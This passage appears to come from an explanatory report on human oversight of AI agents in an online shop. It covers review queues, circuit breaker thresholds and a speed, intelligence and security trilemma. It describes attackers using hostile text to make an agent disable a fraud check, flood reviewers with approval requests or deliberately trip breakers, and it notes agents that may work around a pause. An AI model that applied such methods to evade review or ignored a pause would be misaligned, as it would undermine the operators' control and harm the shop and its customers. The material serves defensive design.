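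| Switch off the fraud check | the setting, but not the fraudulent payments | before |
| Pay a supplier | no | before |

If only one request in 20 has to wait, a single reviewer is busy half the time.

An action should count as "reversible" only if its consequences can be undone as well as the setting. Suppose fraud costs the shop an extra 40 dollars a minute while the fraud check is off. If someone reviews the change half an hour later, the shop has already lost 1,200 dollars. An attacker who got the agent to switch the check off will have many fraudulent payments ready, so the loss will be higher than the usual rate suggests.

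Telukunta and colleagues base their account of human oversight on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to absorb. For human oversight, they require that people's capacity, multiplied by the help their tools give them, at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They admit that this variety is hard to measure, so an operator will find it easier to count requests and minutes. They also argue that an organisation must meet this condition to show the effective human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

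They describe, for example, sending the reviewer a short account of what an agent intended, how it deviated and what fix it proposes, instead of the raw record. If that cut a review from 30 seconds to 10, four people could do the work of ten. But if a language model writes the account after reading hostile text, the account becomes a new point of attack. Essential details, such as the amount and recipient, should therefore come directly from the pending action.

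An attacker can also exhaust the reviewers. If hostile text makes one agent request an approval every second, keeping up with that agent alone takes 30 reviewers. Genuine requests wait behind the false ones, and tired reviewers may approve whatever they see. A quota for each agent limits this, because an agent that exceeds its quota can wait without delaying the others.

### Circuit breakers

When a person reviews actions afterwards, something else has to stop the damage in the meantime. A circuit breaker pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, as when the exchange paused trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash. It can react to the combined effect of many commands that are each acceptable, whereas a safety filter checks one command at a time. Unlike a token budget, a circuit breaker normally allows work to resume. The software may first let a few trial actions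 through and restore normal service if they succeed.

Someone has to choose the breaker's threshold. Suppose the shop's agents issue refunds at random times, averaging 4 an hour, and the breaker counts each hour's refunds separately.

| Breaker trips at | False alarms without an attack | Extra refunds an attacker can obtain each hour | Extra refunds needed to trip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds | one every 5 days | 5 | 6 |
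| 12 refunds | one every 46 days | 7 | 8 |
| 15 refunds | one every 6 years | 10 | 11 |

The last two columns, which assume an hour with exactly 4 genuine refunds, show why it is hard to choose a threshold under attack. The breaker limits how much a patient thief can take without tripping it, but it doesn't stop the theft. A higher threshold makes the breaker harder to trip on purpose but also raises that limit.

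An attacker who wants to harm the shop rather than steal from it can deny service to customers by deliberately tripping the breaker. If the threshold is 12 and each trip stops refunds for an hour, the attacker could keep honest customers waiting for most of the day with about eight extra refunds per trip.

Several changes make this attack harder. The shop can give each customer or agent a separate breaker so that one source can't stop all the others, though an attacker with many accounts can get around this. It can also count only events that are hard for an attacker to produce, such as refunds on orders that customers have paid for and received. When a breaker trips, the software can send refunds to a person instead of stopping them. One reviewer can easily handle 12 refunds an hour but could not keep up with 12,000.

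The same weakness exists in any protection with a fallback. An attacker who can trigger the safety controller in the queue example makes the shop pay for every spare server. Rosenthal's gate cautiously blocks any proposal whose simulation fails to finish, so someone who could make the simulation fail would freeze the column's targets. The operator should therefore choose a fallback the system can tolerate for as long as an attack may last.

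A breaker may also fail when someone needs it. Drawing on their experience running agent systems in large companies, Telukunta and colleagues report that override paths, rollbacks and circuit breakers "retained their value only when exercised" in scheduled drills with deliberate faults. They give no figures, but the advice takes little effort to follow. A drill can also show whether the agents obey the pause or look for another way to finish the job.

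### "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two"

All these designs bear on Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma, which says that an AI system can't be fast, smart and secure at once. They argue that a fast and smart system has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure system has to check everything slowly, because AI can't be trusted to do the checking. A secure and fast system has to use deliberately limited models.

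This is convincing for a single decision if checking it takes as much understanding as making it, but many decisions take less understanding to check. A language model may need minutes to work out a payment limit, but a program can check in a microsecond that the number lies between 10 and 60. The program doesn't have to process the model's reasoning or rely on the text the model has read.

The three properties can also be split between loops. In Du and Chan's design, the supervisor is smart and slow, while the controller and the filter are fast and verifiable. Having a model write the controller's code in advance separates the properties further, since engineers can take weeks to verify code that later reacts in milliseconds. But the finished controller can't use the model's judgement when something unexpected happens.

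Permissions that the operator sets before the run work similarly, because the operator does the slow thinking before the agent reads any hostile text. If an action is reversible, it can be checked afterward. For example, the agent can change its own copy of the code at full speed, provided that someone reviews the copy before the merge. Security checks still take time, but they happen when waiting does less harm.

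Such measures ease the trilemma but don't remove it. A filter also blocks some good decisions, as Rosenthal's did at the operating point it made unusable, so the system loses some smartness. The average delay can also be misleading. If 95% of actions pass a filter almost instantly and the rest wait 30 seconds for a person, the average delay is only 1.5 seconds. But an attacker will aim for actions that should wait but whose harm the filter can't recognise.

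The trilemma holds for open-ended judgements about meaning. The bug report that blames the fraud check for failed payments requires such a judgement. The decision to switch the check off depends on whether the report is true, and checking values against a permitted range can't establish that. A second model could answer quickly, but the same report might mislead it. An engineer could investigate, but that might take an hour. Or the shop could permanently prevent the agent from changing the fraud check, but then the agent couldn't repair the payments if the report is true.
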